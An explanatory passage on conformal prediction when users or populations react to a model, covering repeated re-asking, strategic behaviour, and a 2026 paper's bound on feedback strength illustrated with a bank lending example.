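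Users can also cause a shift without changing the topic, for example by asking again when they dislike a cautious answer. If a false claim survives deletion in 10% of independent attempts, a person who asks five times has a 41% chance of receiving it at least once. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers a related case, in which people change their own details in response to a model, for instance to qualify for something. Standard conformal methods did not maintain their guarantee in this setting, but a version designed for it did.

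Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, work out how much of this feedback a guarantee can withstand. Their theory covers predictors in general and their experiments include credit scoring, but not language models. They consider a system that its owner retrains until it and people's reactions to it have settled down. Let $D(f)$ be the distribution of cases that arises when the owner deploys predictor $f$. The strength of the feedback is a number $L$ such that, for any two predictors $f$ and $g$,

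$$\mathrm{TV}(D(f), D(g)) \le L \cdot d(f, g).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the predictors, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

In their lending example, a bank grants a loan to every applicant whose credit score, between 0 and 1, reaches a cut-off. Receiving the loan changes the applicant's probability of default by $\lambda$. The feedback is $L = \lambda B$, where $B$ is the greatest density of applicants at any score (1 if they are spread evenly). If a loan changes the probability by 0.2 and the greatest density is three times the average, $L$ is 0.6.

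When $L$ is below 1, a useful guarantee is still possible, but it requires about $1/(1-L)^2$ times as much data as it would without feedback. The bank would need roughly six times as much, or 100 times as much if $L$ were 0.9. When $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the chosen error rate and an informative prediction in every such environment. The bank could still keep its error rate at zero by predicting "repaid or not repaid" for every applicant, but that prediction would be uninformative.
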